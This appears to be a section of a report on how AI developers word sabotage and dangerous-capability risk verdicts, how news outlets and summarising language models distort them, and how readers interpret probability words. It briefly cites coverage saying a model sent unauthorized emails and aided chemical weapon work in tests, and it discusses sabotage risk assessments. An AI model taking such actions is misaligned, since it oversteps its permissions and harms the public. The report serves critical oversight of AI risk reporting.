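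Small changes to a rating's wording can also matter. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Anthropic publishes sabotage risk report assessing Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) changed this to "very low but not zero". A one-in-a-billion risk is not zero, but most people would call it negligible, so readers of the newspaper's version can't tell that Anthropic thought the risk deserved attention.

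METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible". A news aggregator's machine-written summary of that review is headlined *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. The headline drops "very", a difference that made the news when Anthropic changed its own rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

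Other coverage left out the rating and kept the incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* opens with three bullet points about risky behaviour. According to one, the model "assisted in chemical weapon development and sent unauthorized emails". Someone who read only the bullet points would not learn that Anthropic considered the overall risk very low, and only the first mentions that the behaviour occurred in tests. An editor could reasonably argue that specific incidents are more newsworthy than a company's assessment of its own model.

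### The August rating in two news accounts

Two accounts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show what can happen when one summary is based on another. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) the day the report came out. Three days later, SC Media published a brief for security professionals, citing SiliconANGLE's story as its source.

| Point | Anthropic | SiliconANGLE | SC Media |
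|---|---|---|---|
| February rating for sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" | "Very low" | "Very low" |
| How bad sabotage could be | Nearly as bad as the other catastrophes it prioritises (February report) | "Smaller hazards" | "Smaller hazards" |
| Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress | No, but less confident than before | No, but less confident than before | Not mentioned |
| When Anthropic disclosed the break-ins | July | June | June |

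Both accounts correctly reported the main news, the higher rating and the reason for it. But SiliconANGLE left out "but not negligible", misstated how severe sabotage could be and gave the wrong month, and SC Media repeated all three errors. A security manager who compared the two accounts might take their agreement as confirmation, even though one is a copy of the other.

On automated research, SiliconANGLE gave the threshold, reported Anthropic's finding that progress had not reached it, and explained that Anthropic was less confident in this finding because the models were improving faster than its best internal tests could easily measure. The SC Media brief reduced this to "a growing uncertainty in assessing the pace of AI progress". It left out the finding, so readers could not tell what Anthropic was uncertain about.

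Both accounts also made the risk sound lower than Anthropic had rated it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but SiliconANGLE wrote that the speedup in Anthropic's research "is not believed to be a risk", and SC Media wrote of accelerating development "without posing a perceived risk".

A longer story can keep more detail, as The Next Web's did by including Anthropic's reasons for changing the rating. These few examples can't show how often journalists make such mistakes, but they do show that lost detail can make findings seem either more or less alarming. Anthropic's own summaries of the survey were more reassuring than the original answers, while some outside accounts of its reports were more alarming than the reports.

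### How language models read probability words

AI models wrote some of these summaries. NDTV labels its bullet points as AI-generated and checked by its newsroom. PulseAugur, the aggregator that dropped "very", names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, as the writer. How such models handle words like "unlikely" affects what people learn about a verdict.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". It asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each expression stood for, then compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

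The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and largely agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the rest, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. The gap seemed to be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this was weak.

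This difference matters most when a model is the writer. Suppose a model reads that a risk is 30% and describes it as "unlikely". If people take that word to mean a lower number than the model does, they will think the risk is below 30%. In that case, a model that converted a person's "unlikely" into a number would also make the risk look larger than the person meant.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a random number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four models, all small, were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would have had by answering "50" every time.

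Today's best models are newer than any of these and would probably do at least as well as GPT-5.5, since larger models usually did better. But the small models did much worse, and publishers that summarise thousands of documents have a reason to use cheap models. The test also used isolated words, whereas a system card uses them in sentences about subjects on which a model may already be biased.

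Readers' own views about a claim can distort how they translate a probability word into a number. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Belem and colleagues gave models statements that a speaker had qualified with a probability word, and asked how likely the speaker thought each statement was. The models gave the same word a higher number when they judged the statement true than when they judged it false. People made the same mistake, but to a much smaller degree.

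In a capability verdict, a model that assigns a low probability to AI-assisted weapons could therefore understate a developer's "likely", and one that assigns them a high probability could overstate a developer's "unlikely". The reader would then get a mixture of the developer's judgement and the model's, with no way to separate them. These studies did not test capability verdicts, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

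### Turning numbers into words

Models also have trouble turning numbers into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and allergic reactions to drugs. Each prediction was a set of 100 probabilities, clustered tightly if the forecast was certain and loosely if it was not. The predictions combined ten levels of likelihood with ten levels of certainty. The models had to describe how likely the event was using one of the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases, and how certain the prediction was using one of seven phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

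The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again. But their choices often didn't follow the numbers, for example when a model used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They did substantially worse on certainty than on likelihood. The problem remained even when they had the exact figures and didn't need to work them out from the 100 probabilities.

The result for certainty may understate the models' ability. Even the least certain predictions were fairly precise. For a probability near 50%, their likely error was about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for the most certain predictions. It would be reasonable to call nearly all of these "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that left some phrases unused. Six of the nine models were also small, and the strongest was GPT-5.4. Still, a summary that conveys how likely something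 is but garbles how good the evidence is would lose the same information that SC Media's brief did.

### Summaries made from summaries

Even a model that translated every word perfectly could mislead people if it had read only an abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines whether abstracts make stronger claims than the articles they summarise. Thelwall had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. 14,149 articles received all three scores.

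In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, where researchers usually explain what could be wrong with their results. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the claims were about equally strong in all three sections. A model blocked by a journal's paywall may see only the abstract and so miss the most cautious part of the article.

This is evidence only of a risk of overstatement, because the model was given the whole article when it rated the text and never wrote a summary from an abstract alone. Thelwall also used only one model and one publisher, and did not compare the ratings with human ones, reasoning that what mattered was how a model would read the text.

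The system card for Opus 4.6 has the same structure as these articles. In the abstract, Anthropic said it had released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards, but did not mention the survey, the "gray zone" or its expectation that models could cross the threshold in the near future. Even a careful person or model that read only the abstract could not pass on those qualifications.

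## Experiments on whether wording changes judgements and decisions

In most experiments on probability words, participants say what a phrase means. But a regulator who reads that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability also has to judge how dangerous the model is and decide what to do about it. Wording could affect the interpretation, the judgement or the decision, and an effect on one need not carry over to the next.

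Suppose a regulator demands extra safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of a dangerous capability is above 5%. A change in wording that raises its estimate from 20% to 40% doesn't affect the decision, but one that raises it from 4% to 6%, a much smaller difference, reverses it. Readers can also understand a phrase without believing it. Someone who distrusts a developer may know that the developer means 10% by "unlikely" and still put the chance at 40%.

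### Experiments on AI documents

No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of a dangerous-capability or AI risk verdict and measured how officials, experts or the public responded. Claims about how such wording affects these readers therefore rest on evidence from other fields. The closest work on AI is about document format.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a card summarising an AI system's risks and benefits with a more descriptive report covering the same content. Participants read about two hypothetical systems, one of which recognised licence plates, and did a writing task suited to their role. AI developers, for example, had to email an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. This choice resembles a company's decision about releasing a model, but the experiment compared two kinds of document rather than two ways of stating the same risk.

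*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a clearer way to present AI test results. In interviews for the paper, everyone from the policy world said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. This makes the wording of the takeaway more important, but the interviews don't show what officials would do after reading one.

A direct experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give officials identical test results, end half of the summaries with "we cannot rule out this capability" and the other half with "we have no definitive evidence of this capability", and ask everyone how likely the capability is, how concerned they are and what safeguards they would require, if any. Finding enough officials would be harder. If one wording raised the share who demand safeguards from 50% to 60%, the researchers would need nearly 400 officials in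 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Researchers writing to policymakers

The closest parallel to a developer writing for a regulator comes from economics. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) had 145 academic researchers describe real findings to 66 policymakers in five countries. Most of the policymakers were central government civil servants, and about three-quarters had been involved in decisions about adopting a policy.

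Each researcher saw the results of two published studies, for example that a letter had raised take-up of health insurance by 1.2 percentage points. For each study, they wrote a number for the size of the effect and picked a word from a list that included "tiny", "substantial" and "enormous". They then chose the version they would rather send, which made it more likely to reach the policymaker.

About half of the researchers could earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed the true effect accurately. The others had to imagine that they wanted a government grant or the policymaker's attention, and their chance of a bonus rose with the size of the policymaker's guess. Researchers aiming for accuracy preferred words to numbers 13% of the time, and those trying to persuade preferred them 41% of the time. The persuaders also used words more often when the true effect was small and a number would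 have looked unimpressive.

To compare words with numbers, Thaler and colleagues asked 22 other researchers what size of effect people would expect from each word. The persuaders' numbers were 13% larger than those of researchers aiming for accuracy, while their words implied effects 49% larger. If a researcher aiming for accuracy conveyed an effect of 6 percentage points, a typical persuader would have conveyed about 6.8 in numbers and 8.9 in words. The persuaders mostly replaced words like "small" and "modest" with words like "considerable" and "substantial", which are hard to call false, and few used "enormous".

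The policymakers did not know which researchers were trying to persuade them, and their guesses were 22% higher when the message came from a researcher who was. It is much less certain that words misled them more than numbers did. When the researcher was trying to persuade them, their guesses were 23% higher after a word than after a number, but this comparison used only 57 responses, and the data are compatible with anything from about 17% lower to 82% higher.

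Policymakers Lab's two-page summary for policymakers, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, omits this uncertainty. It also includes the line that experts "communicated effects that were 49% larger when they use language". The 49% compares the words of researchers who wanted to persuade with the words of those who wanted to be accurate, but a busy official could misread it as a comparison between words and numbers.

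### What readers do when they know about the incentive

Thaler and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with members of the American public, which gives clearer evidence about words and numbers. Senders described the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and receivers guessed the chance from the message. Some senders could earn money if the receiver's guess was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low.

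When senders used numbers, receivers' guesses were 16 percentage points higher if the sender wanted a high guess than if the sender wanted a low one. The gap was about 32 points when senders used words. Even when senders were honest, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 8.7 points after a word, compared with 2.5 points after a number.

Some of the difference arose because senders who preferred words slanted their messages more, so receivers who got words were more often dealing with people who wanted to exaggerate. But the same senders also slanted words more often than numbers. In 28% of cases they slanted only the word, and in 2% they slanted only the number. Thaler and colleagues think words offer deniability. Someone who knows the chance is 57% would be lying if they wrote "66%", but could defend "probable".

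Numerical ranges also let senders slant their estimates in a similar way. When other senders could choose between an exact number and a ten-point range, they chose the range 22% of the time if they wanted the receiver to guess accurately and more than half the time if they wanted to persuade. A developer that replaces "unlikely" with a range could therefore still choose one that favours it.

Half of the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain. To correct for the slant in word messages, they should have moved their guesses by about 16 points in the opposite direction, but they made no detectable adjustment. This is worrying for AI verdicts because regulators may also fail to correct for slanted wording, even though they know that a developer usually gains from looking safe. However, a regulator can question the developer and compare its verdict with other evidence, whereas the receivers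 had only one sentence from a stranger.

Thaler and colleagues caution that their results don't show that researchers usually misrepresent findings. Most researchers did not inflate their numbers even when they could earn money by doing so anonymously. Developers, by contrast, repeatedly publish verdicts under their own names. The risk to their reputation could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to prefer words to numbers, because a wrong number is easier to expose than an overly favourable description.

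The result is evidence that slanted messages change what officials believe. The study did not test whether they also change what officials do, because the policymakers guessed the size of an effect and did not decide whether to adopt the policy.

### "Likely" and 75% in paid decisions

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) measured a choice directly. They recruited 200 people in the UK, who each drew five lottery tickets that paid £2 if they won. One group read the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and the other read it as a phrase from the IPCC's scale, such as "likely".

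Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer generated a random offer between £0 and £2, and the sale went ahead if the offer was higher than the participant's price. Participants could not gain by naming a false price under this rule, so each price shows how much the ticket was worth to the participant.

| Phrase | Number | Average payout of such a ticket | Average price with the number | Average price with the phrase |
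|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| Unlikely | 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| Likely | 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

For the three highest chances, people who read phrases asked for 10 to 14 pence less. These simple comparisons are only suggestive, because each difference would be at least this large about 8–9% of the time if the format had no effect.

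On average, people took "likely" to mean about 69%, which could explain why they asked for less than people who had read "75%". But Bodenberger and Thommes also compared people who had translated a phrase roughly as intended with people of similar age and the same gender who had seen the number. Those who took "likely" to mean 75–80% still asked for about 23 pence less than those who had read "75%". For "about as likely as not", the difference was 14 pence, and both differences were statistically significant. So wording can change a choice even when readers understand the phrase correctly.

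Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. If one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains an unknown mixture, most people would rather bet on the first. Similarly, someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% may value the ticket less because they can't be sure of the guess.

Participants in the study wanted about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, although it pays out only 2 pence on average. Many of them may have misunderstood the task or simply wanted to gamble. For the 50% ticket, the phrase group's prices were closer to the average payout than the numbers group's, so phrases did not always lead to worse decisions.

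The effect may also be weakest for verdicts about catastrophes, which matter most. These verdicts concern losses and usually low probabilities, whereas the experiment involved only gains, and the phrases had no clear effect at low probabilities. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier research that suggests people may dislike ambiguity only when they stand to gain and the chance is moderate or high. The result applies more naturally to a claim such as "our safeguards will likely stop misuse". An official might rely on those safeguards less than if the developer had written "75%", even if the official took "likely" to mean 75%.

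### Labelling evidence as weak

A developer can also tell readers how good the evidence behind a verdict is. Health researchers have tested the effect of including such information in a message.

In *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), American adults saw a graphic suggesting that eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In the first experiment, 949 people read that the evidence for this was either "high" or "low" in quality or certainty. In the second, 1,191 people read "high quality", "low quality" or nothing about the quality of the evidence. Everyone then gave ratings from 1 to 7. The second experiment produced these averages:

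| Rating | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| How effective eye protection seemed | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| How likely they were to wear it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

In the second experiment, the "low quality" label clearly reduced trust and made eye protection seem less effective, but differences in what people planned to do were small enough to be chance. In the first experiment, the label affected all three ratings, but plans the least. The label therefore affected people's plans less than their beliefs in both experiments.

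Schneider and colleagues concluded that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. This slightly overstates their result, because it treats a statistically nonsignificant difference as no difference, a mistake that Murphy and colleagues also found in psychology articles. For trust and perceived effectiveness, people who saw no label averaged about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's average to the "high" group's. Still, if a system card has no information about the strength of its evidence, readers may assume that the evidence is better than it is.

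Readers in the first experiment responded to the words "low" and "high" in the label, but whether the label referred to the "quality" or the "certainty" of the evidence made no difference to any of the three ratings.

### The same warning in two countries

In a later pair of trials, a plain warning affected beliefs in one country and plans in the other. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports on responses from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway who read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses helps to prevent COVID-19. Some versions explained in plain language how uncertain the evidence was, some used the standard terms of GRADE (a system for rating medical evidence), and some did neither.

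In the US, 67% of people who read no explicit statement agreed that not enough was known to be sure about the effects of glasses. Among those who read the plain statement, 89% agreed. Among those who read GRADE's terms, 80% agreed, but the increase from 67% could be due to chance. In Norway, 81% of people who read no statement already agreed, which left little room for improvement, and 82% of those who read the plain statement did.

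Holst and colleagues also asked whether people would wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases. In Norway, the plain statement cut the share who said they were likely to from 23% to about 4%, even though it had hardly changed agreement that too little was known. In the US, where the statement had changed agreement, Holst and colleagues reported a drop in this share only when the summary also included a margin of error.

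The question about agreement may have been too crude to explain the Norwegian result. People who already agreed that the evidence was insufficient may have become more convinced, which a count of those who agree would miss. Chance could also have contributed, because each version had only about 70 to 100 readers in each country and plans were one of many secondary outcomes. But the trials at least show that researchers can't safely predict what people will do from whether they agree that the evidence is weak.

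Adding more information about uncertainty sometimes made understanding worse. In the US, 37% of people who read the plain statement correctly said they were more unsure than sure about the benefit, compared with 28% of those whose summary also gave a margin of error. In Norway, the figure fell from 53% to 37%. More readers said they were "very unsure", which overstated the doubt. Most people who saw a margin of error also misinterpreted it. A verdict that states both likelihood and confidence could therefore mislead readers, who may add the two kinds of doubt together.

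### Small changes that had little effect

Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) tested subtler wording in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*. They asked members of the German public to imagine that they had tinnitus and had tried several treatments without success. Participants then read about a fictitious drug called Oroxil. The researchers analysed data from 1,633 participants.

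One version said that "studies show" the drug can reduce tinnitus, and another that "studies indicate" it may. A third added that a full judgement would require further research. Readers of these versions did not clearly differ in how effective they thought the drug was. Their views also did not clearly differ when the text explained that the studies were small, that they covered only people exposed to loud noise at work, or that the manufacturer had not published all its studies.

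Even all three warnings had little effect. Of the people who read them, 47% thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read only two. But people who read three warnings did not differ significantly from people who read one, so the 9-point gap may be due to chance. The wording also made no meaningful difference to whether people intended to take the drug.

Many readers may not have noticed the change from "show" to "indicate". The contrast was also weak because the stronger version said only that the drug "can" reduce tinnitus. People who imagine that nothing else has worked may want to try a drug however poor the evidence is. The trial could also have missed a small effect. Büchter and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, while Schneider's "low quality" label had reduced perceived effectiveness by only 0.19 compared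 with no label.

Another possible reason is that Schneider and colleagues told readers what to conclude about the evidence, while Büchter and colleagues gave them facts and let them draw their own conclusions. A statistician knows why a small or missing study matters, but many other people don't. System cards may have the same problem. METR disclosed that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days. This is useful to an expert, but a legislator may not realise that it is a reason for doubt.

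These results also suggest that some differences in developers' wording don't matter much. If readers respond almost the same way to "show" and "indicate", they may also respond similarly to "no evidence" and "no indication". This inference does not extend to phrases that suggest different conclusions, such as "no evidence" and "cannot rule out", which this trial did not test.

### A whole report or a short extract

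Bali and Martire also found no effect when they gave lay readers a whole forensic report and varied the format of its conclusion. *Current state* (Kennedy and Champod, 2026), a review of how experts assess DNA results, reports this finding.

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a report's conclusion expressed the same strength of evidence in one of three ways: as a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a random match, or as "strong" support. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how much weight they would give the whole report in deciding whether the suspect was guilty.

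Other experiments, in which people read a short account of the evidence, have found that format has a large effect. People sometimes take weak support for guilt as a sign of innocence, which is called the weak evidence effect. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and other colleagues, 64% of participants did this when the expert used words, compared with 13% when the expert used a number. Showing the whole verbal scale alongside the words reduced the figure to 32%.

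Kennedy and Champod suggest that the key difference is length, since earlier studies used snippets and Bali and Martire used a full report. This is plausible because someone who sees only a conclusion must judge by that alone, while someone with the whole report can also consider the expert's methods and qualifications. For example, if the conclusion accounts for a fifth of a reader's overall rating, wording that shifts their rating of the conclusion by ten points will shift the overall rating by only two.

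But Bali and Martire's study differed in two other ways. The researchers tested only strong evidence, so nobody could have mistaken weak support for counter-evidence. They also asked about the report as a whole, so readers could have understood the three conclusions differently and still given the report the same weight. The null result is therefore good evidence that these formats didn't matter much to the overall judgement of a strong report. We can't infer much from it about how people would read a weak or inconclusive report, and "cannot rule out" is closer to the weak case.

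Morrison and colleagues favour stripped-down texts for now, because details of a case can influence readers in ways that researchers can't control. This makes sense for measuring a phrase's effect by itself, but researchers need documents like Bali and Martire's to find out whether the phrase still matters when a reader has 200 other pages.

Numbers did not solve the problem in the shorter experiments either. If the odds that a suspect is the source are 1 to 100, evidence that is a million times more probable if the suspect is the source should raise them to 10,000 to 1, according to Bayes' rule. But in many of the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, such evidence raised people's odds by less than a factor of ten, which would leave them below 1 to 10, whether its strength was expressed in words or numbers. In one experiment, people reached about the same conclusion whether the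 evidence was 550 or 550,000 times more probable if the suspect was the source. If people treat tiny risks the same way, a developer that replaces "very low" with "one in a million" may get much the same reaction as one that writes "one in a thousand".

### How far this applies to a regulator

Of these experiments, only the one by Thaler and colleagues tested its messages on officials. Those 66 policymakers had volunteered through a university and probably had more experience with research than most of their peers. The sample was also small, so a null result would be very weak evidence that wording has no effect. If researchers split 66 officials into two equal groups and one wording led half of its readers to demand safeguards, the other wording would have to persuade about 81% of its readers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

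Expertise could make readers either more or less sensitive to wording. In the lottery experiment, people who scored in the top half on a numeracy test asked for about 40 to 60 pence less for the 1% ticket than the lowest scorers did, so their prices were much closer to its real value. Regulators who are good with numbers may therefore handle very small risks better. In Schneider's first experiment, more numerate people also responded more strongly to the difference between "high" and "low" quality evidence, as careful readers should. But Holst and colleagues found no credible sign that numeracy or education changed the effect of their warnings.

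The stakes in these experiments were also small. A lottery ticket paid at most £2, the policymakers could earn a $5 bonus for their guesses, and the participants in the health studies only imagined a decision. A regulator whose mistake could expose the public to a weapon, or keep a useful model off the market, has much more reason to ask for the test results behind a verdict. Developers also have more at stake. A possible $10 bonus and an imaginary grant were enough to triple researchers' use of words, and a delayed release would cost a developer far more.

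The effect of wording may depend most on how much the regulator reads. Technical staff who study a full system card resemble Bali and Martire's readers, and the wording of one sentence may not affect them much when the evidence is strong. A minister with only a one-page briefing is closer to the people who read short summaries in the other experiments. The clearest risk for the minister is that a verdict without any statement about its evidence will seem better supported than it is.

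Wording can also determine a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. When a legal duty depends on a threshold, a verdict that a model "does not reach" the threshold can remove the duty even if the regulator doubts the verdict. None of these experiments tested a phrase with this legal effect.

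## Ways to write a verdict that is harder to misread

A short verdict leaves readers to guess how close the model is to a threshold, how hard the testers looked and how sure they are. A full verdict would cover eight points. Researchers have tested only some of these points on readers, and none of them in a capability verdict.

| Part | Question it answers | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What could the model help someone do, and who is that person? | Only proposed |
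| Threshold and distance | Where is the line, and how close is the model to it? | Only proposed |
| Detection | How likely were the tests to reveal the ability? | Partly: people gave more weight to 50 tests than to one in invented dialogues |
| Elicitation | How hard did testers try to bring the ability out? | Only proposed |
| Likelihood | How probable is it that the model has the ability? | Yes, as numbers printed beside words |
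| Confidence | How good is the evidence? | Yes, in health summaries, with mixed results |
| Judges | Who reached the verdict, and who disagreed? | Partly: people gave more weight to reliable sources in invented dialogues |
| Conditions | What result would change the verdict? | Only proposed |

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, proposes asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The claim is the easiest of the three to take for granted. The guide mainly covers boasts, such as calling a model a graduate-level reasoner because it did well on multiple-choice science questions, but the same questions work for reassurances, such as Anthropic's "no indication" sentence about Claude Opus 5.5.

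### Four verdicts on one invented model

Suppose a developer tests an invented model, Model K, to see whether it can help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. These are the results:

- Model K solved 88 of 200 laboratory problems (44%). The developer had decided beforehand that it would call the model "below threshold" only if the score was under 50%.
- The previous model had scored 31% six months earlier.
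- Staff spent three weeks on elicitation but did no fine-tuning, which means training the model further on such tasks.
- Staff guess that the tests would catch 80% of models with the ability, though anything from 60% to 90% is plausible. They put the false-alarm rate at 10%.
- Before testing, staff thought there was a 30% chance that the model had the ability.
- Seven of eight reviewers placed the model below the threshold, and one placed it above.
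- The public version has filters, which blocked 190 of 200 harmful requests.

Bayes' rule then gives about a 9% chance that Model K has the ability, with a range of 5% to 16% across the plausible detection rates. The developer could truthfully publish any of three short verdicts.

From the verdict "Model K is safe to release", a reader can infer that the developer finds the remaining risk acceptable, but not whether this is because the model is weak or because the filters are good. The difference matters a great deal if someone finds a way around the filters.

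**"We found no evidence that Model K can help novices make a biological weapon."** A reader can infer that the tests, if there were any, did not convince the developer that the model has this ability. The chance that it does could be 1% or 40%. A critic could also object that solving 88 laboratory problems, about 26 more than the previous model, is some evidence of the ability.

A reader of the verdict "Model K is below our threshold for biological weapons" can infer that the developer compared the model with a threshold, but not that the score was only six points below it, or that another improvement as large as the last one would put the next model above it.

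A full statement might read:

> We think it very unlikely (about 9%, plausible range 5–16%) that Model K, without its filters, can meaningfully help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It solved 88 of 200 laboratory problems (44%, 95% interval 37–51%). We had decided before testing that a score of 50% or more would stop us from calling it below our threshold. The previous model scored 31% six months ago. Before the tests, we put the chance that Model K had this ability at 30%. We guess that our tests, which included three weeks of elicitation but no fine-tuning, would catch 80% of models with the ability (range 60–90%). Our confidence is low because the 30% and the 80% are both judgements. Seven of eight reviewers agreed with this verdict, and one outside reviewer thought the model was over the threshold. A score of 50% or more, or a laboratory trial that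 shows clear help to novices, would change our verdict.

A reader can now disagree with a particular part of the verdict. Someone who put the chance at 60% before the tests, rather than 30%, would end up at about 25%. Someone who accepts the 30% but thinks the tests would catch only 40% of capable models would end up at about 22%. A regulator who requires a chance below 5% to waive safeguards can see that 9% is too high. The same results would therefore also support "we cannot rule out this ability", which sounds like the opposite of "below threshold".

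### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. A card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

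Under the standard, developers should start with the claim by describing who might misuse the model, how, and which of its abilities would help. One invented example is a small group with about $15,000 and at most undergraduate science training, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Developers should also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out, so readers can judge how hard the test is and whether it resembles the real task.

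Developers should then state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. In another invented example, a score below 60% rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because human novices score 60% and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or higher is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. If developers stated both parts of this rule, readers of a "cannot rule out" verdict could see that the model's score was too high to rule out the skill but did not show that the model was dangerous.

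The elicitation criteria cover which version of the model testers used, which safeguards were active, and what prompts, tools and computing limits the model had. In a third example, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with better software, more resources and the best of five answers. If the 60% line applied to this test, testers would rule the ability out based on the first score but not the second.

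McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how uncertain each score is and how humans did on the same test. They expect the best score to be informative, not just the average, because one dangerous answer could do harm. Other criteria cover how experts wrote and graded the questions.

The last five criteria deal with the verdict itself. Developers should report:

- their conclusion, and how much each test contributed to it
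- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance
- how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold
- how long staff had to consider the results before release
- any notable disagreements, and how the company dealt with them

McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical card in which three of eight team members object, each for a stated reason. Anthropic's "0 of 16" summary of its staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked quite different in this format.

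STREAM still has no criteria for two parts of a full verdict, the probability that the model has the ability and an estimated detection rate. Its criteria also apply only to the reporting, so a model card could get full marks even if the tests it describes are terrible. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. This version covers question sets and similar benchmarks but does not fully cover uplift trials.

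The researchers consulted 23 experts and had five people score two system cards using a near-final draft of the standard, to see whether they reached similar grades. This test doesn't show whether a regulator understands a verdict better when the card meets the standard.

### How three system cards compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and eight of those were met fully by one or more. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

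Each card did much worse than this combined score. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. So companies could improve a lot by copying details that a competitor already publishes.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (On one test the humans had faced a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

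OpenAI's card showed o3 and its predecessor o1 both scoring 59% on a virology test, which looked like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The designers published this recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the card could have noted that the easier version might have reached its ceiling, so that readers would know not to infer much from the tie.

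Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out sample questions and elicitation details to avoid helping attackers or to protect commercially valuable methods. A company that weighs all its evidence together will find it harder to state what would change its verdict. The researchers think such a company could still publish an indicative list of worrying results in advance, without promising to apply it mechanically.

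These figures are old and come from three cards that predate STREAM. All three researchers helped write the standard, so they were judging the cards by their own idea of good reporting, though they invited the companies to object. They chose cards with comparatively detailed reporting, and other companies were probably doing worse at the time. Reporting has since improved in places, including in the cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

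### What Evaluation Cards add

STREAM relies on developers to write better cards. *Evaluation Cards* describes software that gathers already published results and flags what is missing. For each result, the software shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Researchers can view the technical settings, while a summary mode gives the same warnings in plain language. If a developer left out the prompting details, the summary states that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Each test also has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A regulator could quickly see from this that a reassuring score came only from the company selling the model.

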